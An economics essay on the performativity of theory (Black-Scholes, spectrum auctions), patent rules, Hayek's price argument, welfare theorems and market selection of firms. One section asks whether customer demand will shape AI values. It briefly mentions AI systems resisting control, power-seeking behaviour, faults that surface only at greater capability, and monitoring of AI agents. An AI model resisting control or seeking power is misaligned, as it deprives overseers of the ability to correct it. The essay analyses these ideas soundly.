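The performativity thesis, which the sociologist Michel Callon did much to develop, gives economic theory a large role, even if programs without any ideas can reach the outcome that theory predicts. The best-known case is the history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003). Brisset, who has reassessed that history, credits it with establishing the idea.

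A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The exchange began trading such options in April 1973, a few weeks before Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for their value:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share's current price, K the fixed price, T the time left in years, r the interest rate on safe loans, and N the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. Anyone can look up the inputs except σ, the volatility, which is how much the share price will fluctuate. The trader has to estimate it. For a one-year option with S and K both at $100 and r at 5 percent, the formula gives $10.45 if volatility is 20 percent and $14.23 if it is 30 percent.

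The derivation explains why traders could make money with it. Suppose the option sells for $14.23 and a trader believes that volatility will be 20 percent. The trader sells the option, buys 0.64 of a share, and adjusts the holding as the share price moves. In theory, the gains and losses on the shares cancel those on the option, whichever way the price goes, and the trader keeps the difference of $3.78. This requires conditions that no real market meets. Prices must move in small steps with constant volatility, trading must be continuous and free, and people must be able to borrow money and shares easily.

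Black sold sheets of option prices calculated with the formula, and traders took them to the trading floor to find options that were underpriced or overpriced by comparison. By buying the underpriced options and selling the overpriced ones, they moved market prices towards the calculated prices. In the exchange's first months, the two commonly differed by 30 to 40 percent. Within a few years, the typical gap was around 2 percent.

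MacKenzie and Millo conclude that the Black-Scholes formula came to fit prices better for two reasons, and not because it described a pattern that was already there. Traders used the theory to exploit price differences, and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Only the first is clearly an effect of the theory. For example, the United States ended fixed brokerage commissions in 1975, which made it cheaper to adjust holdings constantly, as the theory assumes traders do, but it would have done so without Black and Scholes.

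Economics also helped options trading before there was a formula for pricing options. Options had a bad reputation in the early twentieth century, and MacKenzie and Millo find that economists did much to restore their legitimacy. In *An Equation and Its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) notes that in 1970 the market in derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on another asset) was tiny, and that many kinds now in use were illegal. A pricing formula would have been of little use for those kinds while they were banned. By December 2002, outstanding derivatives contracts worldwide totalled $165.6 trillion.

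The close fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Under the formula, all options on the same shares with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility. Since the crash, options that pay out after a steep fall have cost more than the formula predicts on that basis, as if buyers wanted insurance against another crash. Traders kept using the formula to quote and compare prices, but they adjusted the volatility to fit the market.

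Option theory may even have made the crash worse. Some large investors used it for portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit losses by selling as the market fell. The theory assumes that an investor's sales don't move the price, but they did when many investors sold at once. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* is named for cases like this, in which using a model undermines its assumptions. How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is still disputed.

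Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, studied option-like warrants on the Johannesburg stock exchange in the early twentieth century and concluded that investors already had an intuitive grasp of what made the warrants valuable. If so, the formula described and refined a judgement that traders could already partly make. This does not explain the rapid improvement in Chicago, and the sheets are a plausible cause of some of it.

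### Can a false theory make itself true?

Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005), in *Economics Language and Assumptions*, extended the thesis from finance to management. They argued that even theories that are not true to begin with can become self-fulfilling through the design of institutions, norms about how people ought to behave, and language. For example, a company that assumes its staff will shirk may monitor them closely. The staff then feel distrusted and do only what the monitors can see, which appears to confirm the assumption.

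Felin and Foss (2009) replied in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* that reality limits how far a theory can make itself true. People try many theories and drop most of them, and the ones that last usually do so because they were at least partly right. If the options formula had been badly wrong, traders who relied on it would have lost money to those who did not.

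The formula's history partly supports both sides. It survived because traders profited from it, as Felin and Foss would expect, and its widespread use could not keep prices in line with it after the crash. But its assumption that prices move in small steps was always false, and the market still priced options almost as though it were true for more than a decade, so a theory can evidently govern prices despite being wrong about rare events, until one of them happens.

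This suggests that economic theory changes outcomes when somebody writes it into rules, contracts or tools that other people are paid to use, which would reconcile performativity with the rules view. Black's sheets fit this account, since a trader could earn a living from them. The American auctions of radio spectrum are another test, because the government changed its method on a known date.

Until 1993 the Federal Communications Commission gave licences away. It first held hearings at which applicants argued their merits, then in the 1980s turned to lotteries for mobile phone licences. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many from people who had no plan to run a network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. The lottery rule led directly to this behaviour, which is rent-seeking in Baumol's sense.

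Ronald Coase recommended selling the frequencies in 1959, and William Vickrey published a theory of auctions in 1961. For more than thirty years, neither affected who received a licence. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the Commission adopted a design largely by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. Companies bid in rounds on many licences at once, and bidding stays open on all of them until nobody raises a bid. A company that needs neighbouring regions can therefore change its plans as prices rise. Bidders also have to stay active to keep the right to bid later, which stops them from waiting to see what others will do. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences for $617 million.

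The rules applied to bidders whether or not they believed the theory or knew about it, so the two views can be reconciled so far. But the theory did not supply the whole design. No theorem covered licences that are worth more together than apart, and the designers relied partly on judgement and laboratory trials. Success also depended on other rules, such as those on payment. In a 1996 auction reserved for smaller firms, the government let winners pay in instalments. The winners bid about $10 billion, several of the largest went bankrupt, and some of the spectrum lay idle for years while the courts decided who owned it.

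The reconciliation is incomplete, because ideas sometimes seem to change behaviour when the rewards stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The payoffs were always the same, yet about two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game and about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game.

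It is less clear whether studying economics has a similar effect. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that economics students betrayed their partners about 60 percent of the time in a game of this kind, against 39 percent for other students. But less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics. Frey and Meier (2003) examined this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each term whether to give to two funds for needy students. Economics and business students gave less often, but the gap existed before they took any courses and did not grow with training, which favours self-selection. The result on the name of the game is harder to explain by self-selection, though it comes from small stakes, and nobody knows whether the effect would last in a market where people could lose their businesses by cooperating.

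### Who sets the rules

If companies obtain the rules that reward them, then competition produces the rules too, and through them still decides what gets built. North accepted much of the premise. He thought that people with the power to make rules usually make them in their own interest, with no guarantee that the result will benefit society.

There is plenty of evidence that companies influence the rules that determine their rewards. In the 1880s the Swiss chemical and textile industries opposed patents because they were using processes developed abroad. When Switzerland finally passed a patent law, it covered only inventions that a physical model could represent, which left out dyes and chemical processes. Some of the economists who helped design the spectrum auctions were advising telephone companies that intended to bid.

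Firms can also make rules for one another without a legislature. Moser describes how Elias Howe, the Singer company and two other sewing machine makers pooled their patents in 1856. The pool charged members $5 a machine and outsiders $15. Outsiders turned to a substitute technology that people in the trade already knew was inferior, and sewing speeds improved more slowly until the pool dissolved in 1877.

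A rule that an industry lobbies for does not always change what people make, however. American plant breeders persuaded Congress in 1930 that they needed patents, since anyone could reproduce a new plant from a cutting, but the resulting law did little for invention. Over the next forty years, nearly half of the plant patents were for roses, but fewer than a fifth of new roses were patented, and American breeders created fewer new roses than before.

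The objection succeeds completely only if countries with similar industries end up with similar rules. In 1851 they had not, since Britain and the United States granted patents for fourteen years and Switzerland granted none. Moser argues that governments had mostly adopted their patent laws because of political allegiances and legal tradition, before industries began to lobby hard over patents. The Dutch abolished theirs because a free-trade party won the argument. The world fairs are strong evidence because the rules differed for reasons largely unrelated to technology, and what people invented differed with them. Such independence is harder to find today, when companies lobby intensively and trade agreements push countries towards common patent laws.

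Another answer from McCord and Koralus is that investors and founders set many of the rules inside a company, such as its time horizon and what it measures. They point out that the clothing company Patagonia accepted environmental constraints and built a brand that commands high prices. But a list of firms that kept to their principles and survived leaves out those that did the same and failed, and McCord and Koralus concede that not every structure survives in every market.

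Competition between countries may also make their rules more alike over time. After 1851 European governments began to copy features of the American patent system because American machines had impressed them in London. Switzerland adopted a full patent law in 1907 and the Netherlands restored patents a few years later, both under pressure from trading partners. This partly supports the view that competition decides, though competition took about forty years to have this effect in the Dutch case.

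Margarine was invented and patented in France. Its inventor, who thought the patent protected him, explained the process to Dutch manufacturers. The Netherlands had no patents at the time, so two firms, Jurgens and Van den Bergh, began production in 1871 without owing him anything. Margarine would have existed with or without Dutch patents, but their absence helped determine who made it. The two firms merged in 1927 and became part of Unilever two years later, long after the Netherlands had patents again.

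## The view that market demand is a good guide to human values

Jurgens and Van den Bergh grew because people bought margarine. On the view that market demand is a good guide to human values, this is a good reason to think margarine was worth making. Defenders of this view think a planner, a majority or a few experts would be a worse guide.

### Prices and dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to economists who treated the allocation of resources as a calculation. The best plan would follow by logic if one mind knew every resource, technique and preference, but nobody does. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty, and the people who have this knowledge may never write it down. Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture in economics focused on the same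 argument, according to Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025).

His example was tin. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for it, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users economise, some switch to substitutes, and the users of those substitutes have to adjust in turn, although hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer.

An invented example shows what this achieves. A mine closes, and a market that used 100 tonnes of tin now has 90. A cannery used half of the 100 tonnes and could switch to glass for an extra $5 per kilo of tin saved. An electronics company used the other half and would lose $40 for each kilo it gave up. If a planner cut both companies' supply by 10 percent, it would cost them $225,000 in total. In a market, the price rises until switching is worthwhile for the cannery, which gives up all 10 tonnes at a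 cost of $50,000.

A planner who knew the $5 and $40 figures could order the same thing. But the cannery has a reason to exaggerate its costs to a planner, and no such reason when it decides how much tin to buy.

Hayek thought it very significant that tin users need not know why tin has become scarce. This saves them a great deal of effort, but it also limits what anyone can learn about values from a price. The price rises by the same amount whether the new buyer is a hospital or a collector of toy soldiers. A cannery gives up its tin because someone else will pay more for it, and we need a further argument to show that the other buyer has a better use for it.

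### Choices that cost something

Revealed preference is meant to support the view that market demand is a good guide to human values. If someone buys x at prices p when she could have afforded y (p·x ≥ p·y), economists infer that she prefers x to y. They can also check whether her choices are consistent. For example, she might buy a $10 cinema ticket when lunch costs $9, then a week later buy the lunch for $10 when the ticket costs $8. Either her tastes have changed or no fixed ranking explains her choices.

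Defenders add that choices that require giving something up are better evidence of people's values than statements, because anyone can tell a survey that she would pay $50 to protect a forest without having to pay it. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few it was far larger. This gives the defenders some support, but an exaggeration of about a third is modest, and surveys can include people who have no money to spend.

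Choices can also differ from what people want on reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal preferences, interests and values. A smoker who buys a packet a day while trying to stop reveals a preference she would be glad to lose. Defenders can reply that an outsider can't easily tell her from a smoker who enjoys smoking and has accepted the risk, so anyone who wants to overrule people's choices needs good independent evidence.

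### What "efficient" means

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in general form the first welfare theorem, which is that competitive markets produce efficient outcomes under certain conditions. An outcome is efficient if no rearrangement of the same resources could make one person better off, by her own standards, without making someone else worse off.

The proof is short if we take the stock of goods as fixed. Suppose the market gives each person i the goods xᵢ, and some other arrangement would give them yᵢ, making Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann can't have been able to afford her share of the new arrangement, or she would have bought it, so p·y(Ann) > p·x(Ann). Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as the old one, because if something equally good had been cheaper, they would have bought it and spent the change. Adding everyone up gives:

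Σ p·yᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ

But both arrangements share out the same goods at the same prices, so the left side cannot be larger. The better arrangement therefore doesn't exist. The theorem also covers production, because firms that maximise profit at given prices have already chosen the most valuable output they can make.

Each step holds only under a condition. Ann has to know what she is buying. Her welfare must depend only on her own goods, so that things like her neighbour's smoke don't affect it. Everything that matters to people must be traded in a market. No buyer or seller can be large enough to influence prices.

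The theorem doesn't show that the outcome is fair or that it meets the most urgent needs. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine. A rich patient would pay $2,000 for mild relief, and a poor patient who needs it to survive can pay only $20. If the rich patient gets the dose, the outcome is efficient, because giving it to the poor patient would make the rich one worse off. If the poor patient had owned the dose and refused to sell it, that would have been efficient too, and the theorem gives no basis for ranking the two outcomes.

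The theorem is also little help in understanding invention. Treatment A costs $2,000, so a patient who would pay only $100 goes without it, even though supplying her would cost nothing. This is inefficient by the theorem's standard, but nobody would have developed A without a high price.

Hayek would not have rested the case on this theorem, because he thought an approach that assumes people's knowledge matches the facts leaves out the main thing economists have to explain. His argument is looser than the theorem but fits real markets better, because it requires only that people with local knowledge move in the right direction when prices change.

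### Customers and the values of AI systems

Matthew Barnett (2024), who later co-founded Mechanize, made the AI version of this case in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*. He was replying to people who expect the first team that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can, to determine its values. In his view, they think customers and laws constrain AI products now, but only the makers' intentions will count once AGI arrives. Barnett sees no good reason to expect this change. If systems improve gradually and firms keep selling them, customers and laws should continue to constrain them. He concludes that people should worry less about the virtue of particular AI executives and more about market structure and institutions.

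Barnett is predicting whose wishes AI will serve, and he doesn't claim that the result will be morally admirable. He expects people to use AI mostly for themselves, their families and their friends, as they use their incomes now.

The prediction assumes that engineers can make AI systems behave as intended, since otherwise companies couldn't reliably build what customers want. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends this assumption, arguing that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed those problems in later versions. This responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that engineers will get only one try because nobody could correct a system able to overpower humanity. Barnett et al. expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control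 in some circumstances but not others, leaving time to learn. This is plausible for faults that users notice, but less reassuring for faults that appear only once a system has more power, because customers can't complain about them beforehand.

Barnett also relies on law and social pressure. In April 2024, in a thread called *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he wrote that he expected a strong social response to AI even without campaigners, and that he feared too much regulation more than too little. He found it hard to name a technology that society clearly under-regulates. Ryan Greenblatt replied by naming synthetic biology, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and AI itself. The more Barnett's prediction depends on law, the less it shows about demand, because if regulation keeps AI systems honest, then voters and officials are partly responsible for that result,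 not just customers.

A related argument is that safe systems sell better. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance that developers give up to make a system aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that this tax can be negative, meaning that developers gain more than they give up. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This made models less toxic and much more useful, so companies adopted it whether or not they cared about safety. Anthropic reported in 2022 that such training improved its large models but reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

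Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that customers may be paying for the helpful part of this training, while they often complain when a model refuses a request. The other was that a company compares safety work with everything else it could fund. If spending $10 million on safety brings in $15 million, but spending it on making the model faster brings in $30 million, a company with only $10 million will choose speed. Safety work would pay for itself, but it loses for the same reason that treatment B can lose to treatment A when capital is scarce.

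*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls an investment an "alignment windfall" if it should help align very powerful AI and also improves a company's finances within 3 to 12 months. It contrasts windfalls with work such as preventing AI systems from seeking power, because a system that acquires resources may be more profitable in the short term.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn looks for areas where profit and safety coincide. He thinks the best candidate is software that monitors AI agents, because many businesses will want to know when their agents fail, and the same methods should help to catch more dangerous behaviour later. He notes that computer security accounts for about 5 to 10 percent of spending on information technology, and thinks AI safety could become a similarly large market. His organisation, Apollo Research, builds monitoring products,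 so he has an interest in this being true, but he also expects market feedback to harm theoretical research and most work on AI governance, because neither has a clear business case. He warns that a company that starts by selling safety tests may shift towards tests of ability if customers pay more for them.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) adds that some dangerous abilities have no buyers. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI kills everyone so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No customer today would pay extra for a system that plans so far ahead, so a developer would lose little by leaving the ability out. This is a fair point about extreme cases, but it doesn't cover abilities that are both dangerous and useful, such as finding flaws in software.

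### Planners, majorities and developers

Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains that Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor, had emphasised the lack of incentives under socialism as well as the lack of information. Hayek then argued that central planners would fail even if everyone worked hard for them, because to compile the statistics they need, they have to count as identical many things that differ in place and quality. Better computers can reduce this problem, but they can't process information that nobody has recorded. Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, which leaves planners a larger role in deciding whether a vaccine is safe than in deciding where to send tin.

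Majority voting ignores how much each person has at stake. If 51 residents would each gain $10 from a new road and 49 would each lose $100, the road wins the vote and leaves the town $4,390 worse off. With three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Voters also have little reason to study the options, because one vote rarely changes the result. Milton Friedman pointed out in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that shoppers can each have a tie in the colour they want, whereas voters in the minority have to accept the majority's choice.

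But unlike an auction for the taxi, a vote gives the cleaner with the sick child as much say as the banker who wants to stay dry. Voters can also choose things that nobody can buy alone, such as clean air. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes both prices and election results as useful summaries that lose information. You can't tell from a price who is poor, or from a simple vote how strongly people feel. Prices and votes can correct each other, for example when taxpayers fund the top-up for treatment B but patients decide whether to take it.

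The objection to relying on the judgement of a few AI developers is that they are unlikely to be representative of the people their systems affect, and may mistake their own opinions for common sense. They also gain from decisions that favour their companies. If they are wrong, customers can correct them only by going elsewhere. Yet developers may know about dangers that buyers cannot see. Hobbhahn argues that the most extreme risks have to be prevented before any failure occurs, and that companies that only follow demand would struggle to do this. In such cases demand is not enough, and a developer or regulator also has to use their own judgement.

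### What has to be true

The case for demand depends on four conditions, and real markets meet each of them only partly.

A purchase is evidence of what a buyer wants only if she knows roughly what she is getting. That is easier to know about margarine than about an AI system that behaves well in ordinary use but badly once in a million times.

Market demand is a good guide to human values only if prices include harms to outsiders. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails may suit its buyer perfectly, but demand for it doesn't reflect the harm to its victims, because they are not customers. Taxes, liability or bans have to correct for that harm.

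Customers need competing sellers to choose between. Barnett considers the concentration of AI development in a few firms one of the better reasons to care about developers' own values. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* argues that weak competition is somewhat reassuring, because a firm whose rivals are not close behind can adopt safety measures that put it at a small disadvantage. Both can be right, but the same market can't have enough competition to force developers to follow their customers and also little enough to let them add safety measures that customers don't want.

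Finally, the distribution of income has to be acceptable, because willingness to pay gives more weight to people with more money. Many economists would deal with this by transferring income and leaving prices alone. The second welfare theorem supports this approach in principle, although real taxes also change how much people work and save. If a government gave patients who need treatment B enough money to buy it and they spent the money on something else, defenders of the market could fairly conclude that the patients wanted the other thing more.

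## How strongly competition selects, and what it selects for

Anyone who argues that competition decides what gets built, or that demand constrains producers, assumes that markets remove the firms that get things wrong. Economists have used simple models and the records of real firms to study how quickly markets remove firms, and which ones.

### Winter's two conditions

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's version of the survival argument in his doctoral thesis, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). The argument holds only if firms that behave profitably continue to do so and use their profits to expand.

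Suppose one brewery earns 10 percent a year on its capital and an equally large rival earns 5 percent. If both reinvest everything, the more profitable brewery doubles in size relative to the other in about fifteen years. If its owner spends the profits while the rival's owner reinvests, the less profitable brewery becomes the larger one. And if the more profitable brewery changes its methods every year, by the time it grows it no longer uses the methods that earned the profits.

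Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) suggest in *The Firm as an Interactor* that habits and routines could make behaviour persist. New employees pick these up by imitating colleagues, so a firm can keep its way of working after everyone who devised it has left. But people can imitate only what they see, and they may copy features that had nothing to do with success.

Winter's models showed that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016). In *Competition and Selection* (1987), he described the survival argument as an informal "crutch" for standard theory. He and Richard Nelson also noticed that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions. For example, a factory built to make one product at the lowest cost does best while orders are steady,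 but a more flexible factory does best when they fluctuate. If conditions change often enough, neither type has time to displace the other.

Even when both of Winter's conditions hold, the survivors may not be the firms that maximise profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can give up some profit, and with it some of its own chance of survival, yet still be more likely to survive than its rivals because it has hurt them more. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is $12 minus the number of units they sell between them. If each sells 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one firm sells 5 units instead, the price falls to $3, and that firm earns $15 while its rival earns $12. The first firm has given up $1 of profit, so it is slightly less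 likely to survive a bad year than before, but its rival has lost $4 and is even less likely to survive one.

### Two traders and one bet

Lawrence Blume and David Easley made the survival argument precise for investors in *Evolution and market behavior* (1992) and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They asked whether markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs.

In a simple version, traders A and B bet every round on an event whose true probability is p. A thinks the probability is a, and B thinks it is b. Each trader spends part of his wealth and bets the rest, dividing it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to his belief. The traders then split the whole pool in proportion to what each bet on the correct answer.

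Suppose p is 0.6, and A believes it is 0.6 while B believes it is 0.5. If each stakes $100, A puts $60 on "yes" and B puts $50, with the rest on "no". When the event happens, A receives 60/110 of the $200 pool, or about $109, and B receives about $91. When it doesn't happen, A receives about $89 and B about $111. So A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 1.2 in six rounds out of ten, on average, and by 0.8 in the other four.

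To find out who wins in the long run, we need a measure of how wrong a belief is. Relative entropy is such a measure. For a belief q about an event with true probability p, it is:

D(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the belief is correct and rises as the belief gets further from the truth. If A saves a share sA of his wealth each round and B saves sB, the logarithm of A's wealth relative to B's grows on average by this amount per round:

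D(p‖b) − D(p‖a) + ln(sA/sB)

A's belief is correct, so D(p‖a) is zero. B's error gives D(p‖b) = 0.6·ln(1.2) + 0.4·ln(0.8), or about 0.020. If they save equal shares, the last term is zero and A gains 0.020 a round. After 100 rounds, A typically has about 7.5 times as much as B.

Now suppose A saves 95 percent of his wealth each round and B saves 98 percent. The last term becomes ln(0.95/0.98), or about −0.031, and the sum is −0.011. B gains on A, and after 100 rounds he typically has three times as much as A, although his beliefs are worse. B needs to save only about 97 percent to end up richer than A in the long run. This market selects for a combination of accuracy and thrift, and a small difference in thrift can outweigh a considerable difference in accuracy.

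This also affects what people can learn from prices. In this market, the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. With equal wealth, it starts at 55 cents. If A wins in the long run, the price moves to the correct 60 cents, but if B wins, it moves to 50 cents and stays there. *The Market Organism* (2006) points out that prices need not come to reflect the most accurate beliefs when some traders are more patient than others. Even when everyone is equally patient, selection cannot make this market more accurate than its best-informed trader, because if nobody believes 0.6, wealth goes to whoever is closest.

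Selection is also slow in this example. Even with equal saving, A has about an 18 percent chance of being behind after 100 rounds through bad luck, and a chance below 0.1 percent after 1,000. Those 1,000 rounds take about four years if each is a day's trading, but many centuries if each is the time a company needs to build a factory and find out whether it is profitable.

The market also does not favour whoever has the highest expected return. Suppose a third trader always stakes everything on "yes" at a price of 50 cents. His expected wealth grows by 20 percent a round, compared with 4 percent for A at the same price. But he loses everything the first time the event doesn't happen, and he has only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. A's rule of dividing the stake in proportion to the true probabilities, known as the Kelly rule, gives the fastest typical growth. In *Market Selection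 and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley explain that traders who rationally pursue other goals can lose out to people who follow the rule without any reason for it.

### Mistakes that nobody can bet against

A could profit from B's error because the two could bet directly on the event. Economists call a market complete when people can trade a contract on every outcome that might matter to them. Blume and Easley found that in complete markets, as long as total resources stay within fixed bounds, survival depends only on traders' beliefs and patience, not on their attitudes to risk. This can fail in incomplete markets, where traders with accurate beliefs may disappear even if they are no less patient than the others.

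In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a single asset returns 2 for every 1 invested. An informed trader knows this, while an optimist always expects 3 and never learns. They are equally patient, but the optimist saves more because he expects more from saving. As a result, the informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2 percent in ten periods. If the informed trader could buy a contract that paid out whenever the return was 2, he could take the optimist's money. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but real markets have similar gaps. An investor who thinks that a private start-up will fail, for instance, usually has no way to bet against it.

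In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley turned from traders to firms. They first assumed that firms could grow only by reinvesting their earnings, as in the brewery example. Under reasonable conditions, only firms that maximised profit survived. But the economy did not necessarily settle down, because when successful firms expanded, their extra output lowered prices and made other firms more profitable, which could cause cycles. In some cases the economy produced less than it could have with the same resources, even though every remaining firm was maximising profit.

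When firms in the model can raise money from investors, selection can become weaker. Investors who misjudge a badly run firm can keep it in business for as long as they have money, and in an incomplete market their wealth may grow. On this account, a technology company that has lost money for ten years may be about to repay its investors, or it may survive only because its investors save a lot.

Long survival and high profits can even conflict. Blume and Easley cite work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such firms almost surely fail eventually, because money paid out as dividends cannot cover losses in a bad year. Firms that keep larger reserves than their owners would like have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

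### Which factories close

Real industries are too complicated for these formulas, but we can observe which firms close. It is harder to measure how efficient those firms were, because censuses usually record the value of a factory's sales and not the quantity. A factory that charges more therefore seems to produce more from the same inputs.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying eleven products that come in standard physical units, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread, petrol and block ice. They used the five-yearly American Census of Manufactures from 1977 to 1997. For each plant, they could measure physical productivity, the quantity it made from its inputs, separately from the price it charged. They also estimated how much demand each plant faced at a given price, then checked which plants had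 closed by the next census.

A hypothetical pair of concrete plants shows why the distinction between productivity and profit matters. With the same inputs, one makes 110 loads and sells them at $90 each, while the other makes 100 loads and sells them at $105 each. The first is more productive but takes in $9,900, against $10,500 for the second. If one has to close, it will probably be the more productive one.

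Foster and her co-authors found that plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, so revenue-based measures had understated their advantage. Productive plants and plants facing strong demand were both less likely to close, but differences in demand mattered more. Competition therefore selected for profitability, which depended only partly on productivity.

This partly supports the survival argument, which was always about profit. It gives less support to the hope that competition will pick the best technology, because demand for a plant can be strong for different reasons. Customers may prefer its concrete because it arrives on time, or they may buy it because wet concrete sets before a lorry can bring it from the next town. The plant's survival is good for customers in the first case but may only reflect local market power in the second. The products were also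 chosen for being simple, so we can't infer from the study how strongly selection works on complicated goods whose quality buyers struggle to judge.

### How long badly run firms last

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity. If selection were fast, the least productive would have gone, and the rest would be about equally productive. In *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (2004), Syverson found that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th.

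Hsieh and Klenow (2009) estimated how much such gaps reduce output in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*. They reasoned that if capital and workers could move freely, they would go wherever an extra unit earned most, until it earned about the same everywhere. Large differences suggest that something is blocking that movement, such as subsidised credit for favoured firms or rules that penalise growth. They calculated that if China and India reduced these differences to the American level, manufacturing output from the same inputs would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India.

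Some of the measured differences are probably errors in the data. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021) estimated the size of these errors from how plants' revenue responds when their inputs change. Correcting for them reduced the estimated potential gains from moving resources by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States. Selection in the United States may therefore work better than the raw figures suggest, while most of the gap in India remains.

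Winter's condition that successful firms expand matters because good firms that stay small leave room in the market for bad ones. Hsieh and Klenow's *The Life Cycle of Plants in India and Mexico* (2014) compares how much plants grow with age in those countries and in the United States. In the United States, the average forty-year-old plant employed over seven times as many people as the average plant aged five or under. In India and Mexico, surviving plants roughly doubled in size over the same age range.

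Bloom and Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007) draws on interviews with managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers who didn't know the firms' financial results scored each firm from 1 to 5 on eighteen practices, such as setting targets and tracking faults. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive and profitable, and were more likely to survive. But every country had a tail of very badly managed firms, about half of which was associated with weak competition or with family firms in which control had passed to the eldest son. These results fit the idea that competition removes bad management, but also show that it often hasn't done so.

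A correlation like this could arise because successful firms can afford good managers. Bloom and colleagues tested whether better management raises productivity in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. A consulting firm gave randomly chosen plants five months of free advice on matters such as recording defects and tracking stock. Their productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. So the firms had been missing a large and fairly simple improvement, and competition had not driven them out. Tariffs protected them from imports, and the better-run firms were slow to expand because owners trusted few people outside the family to manage a new plant.

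*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. The sample is small and from one industry, but both of Winter's conditions failed there, since profitable practices lapsed and profitable firms had been slow to grow.

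Competition can select weakly in rich countries too. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that American businesses' growth had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s. Banerjee and Hofmann, in *Corporate Zombies* (2022), studied listed companies in fourteen advanced economies and counted as zombies those that could not cover their interest payments from profits and whose prospects investors rated as poor. The share of zombies rose from about 4 percent in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017. Many of them later recovered. Slow selection therefore has some benefit when nobody can tell which firms will recover, because closing every zombie at once would have destroyed some viable businesses.

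Size can also protect weak firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue, describes research by William Barnett in which large organisations had advantages that shielded them from failure. Small firms without this protection had to compete well to survive, so the small survivors were often stronger competitors than the large ones. The same introduction reports a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results in the model come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

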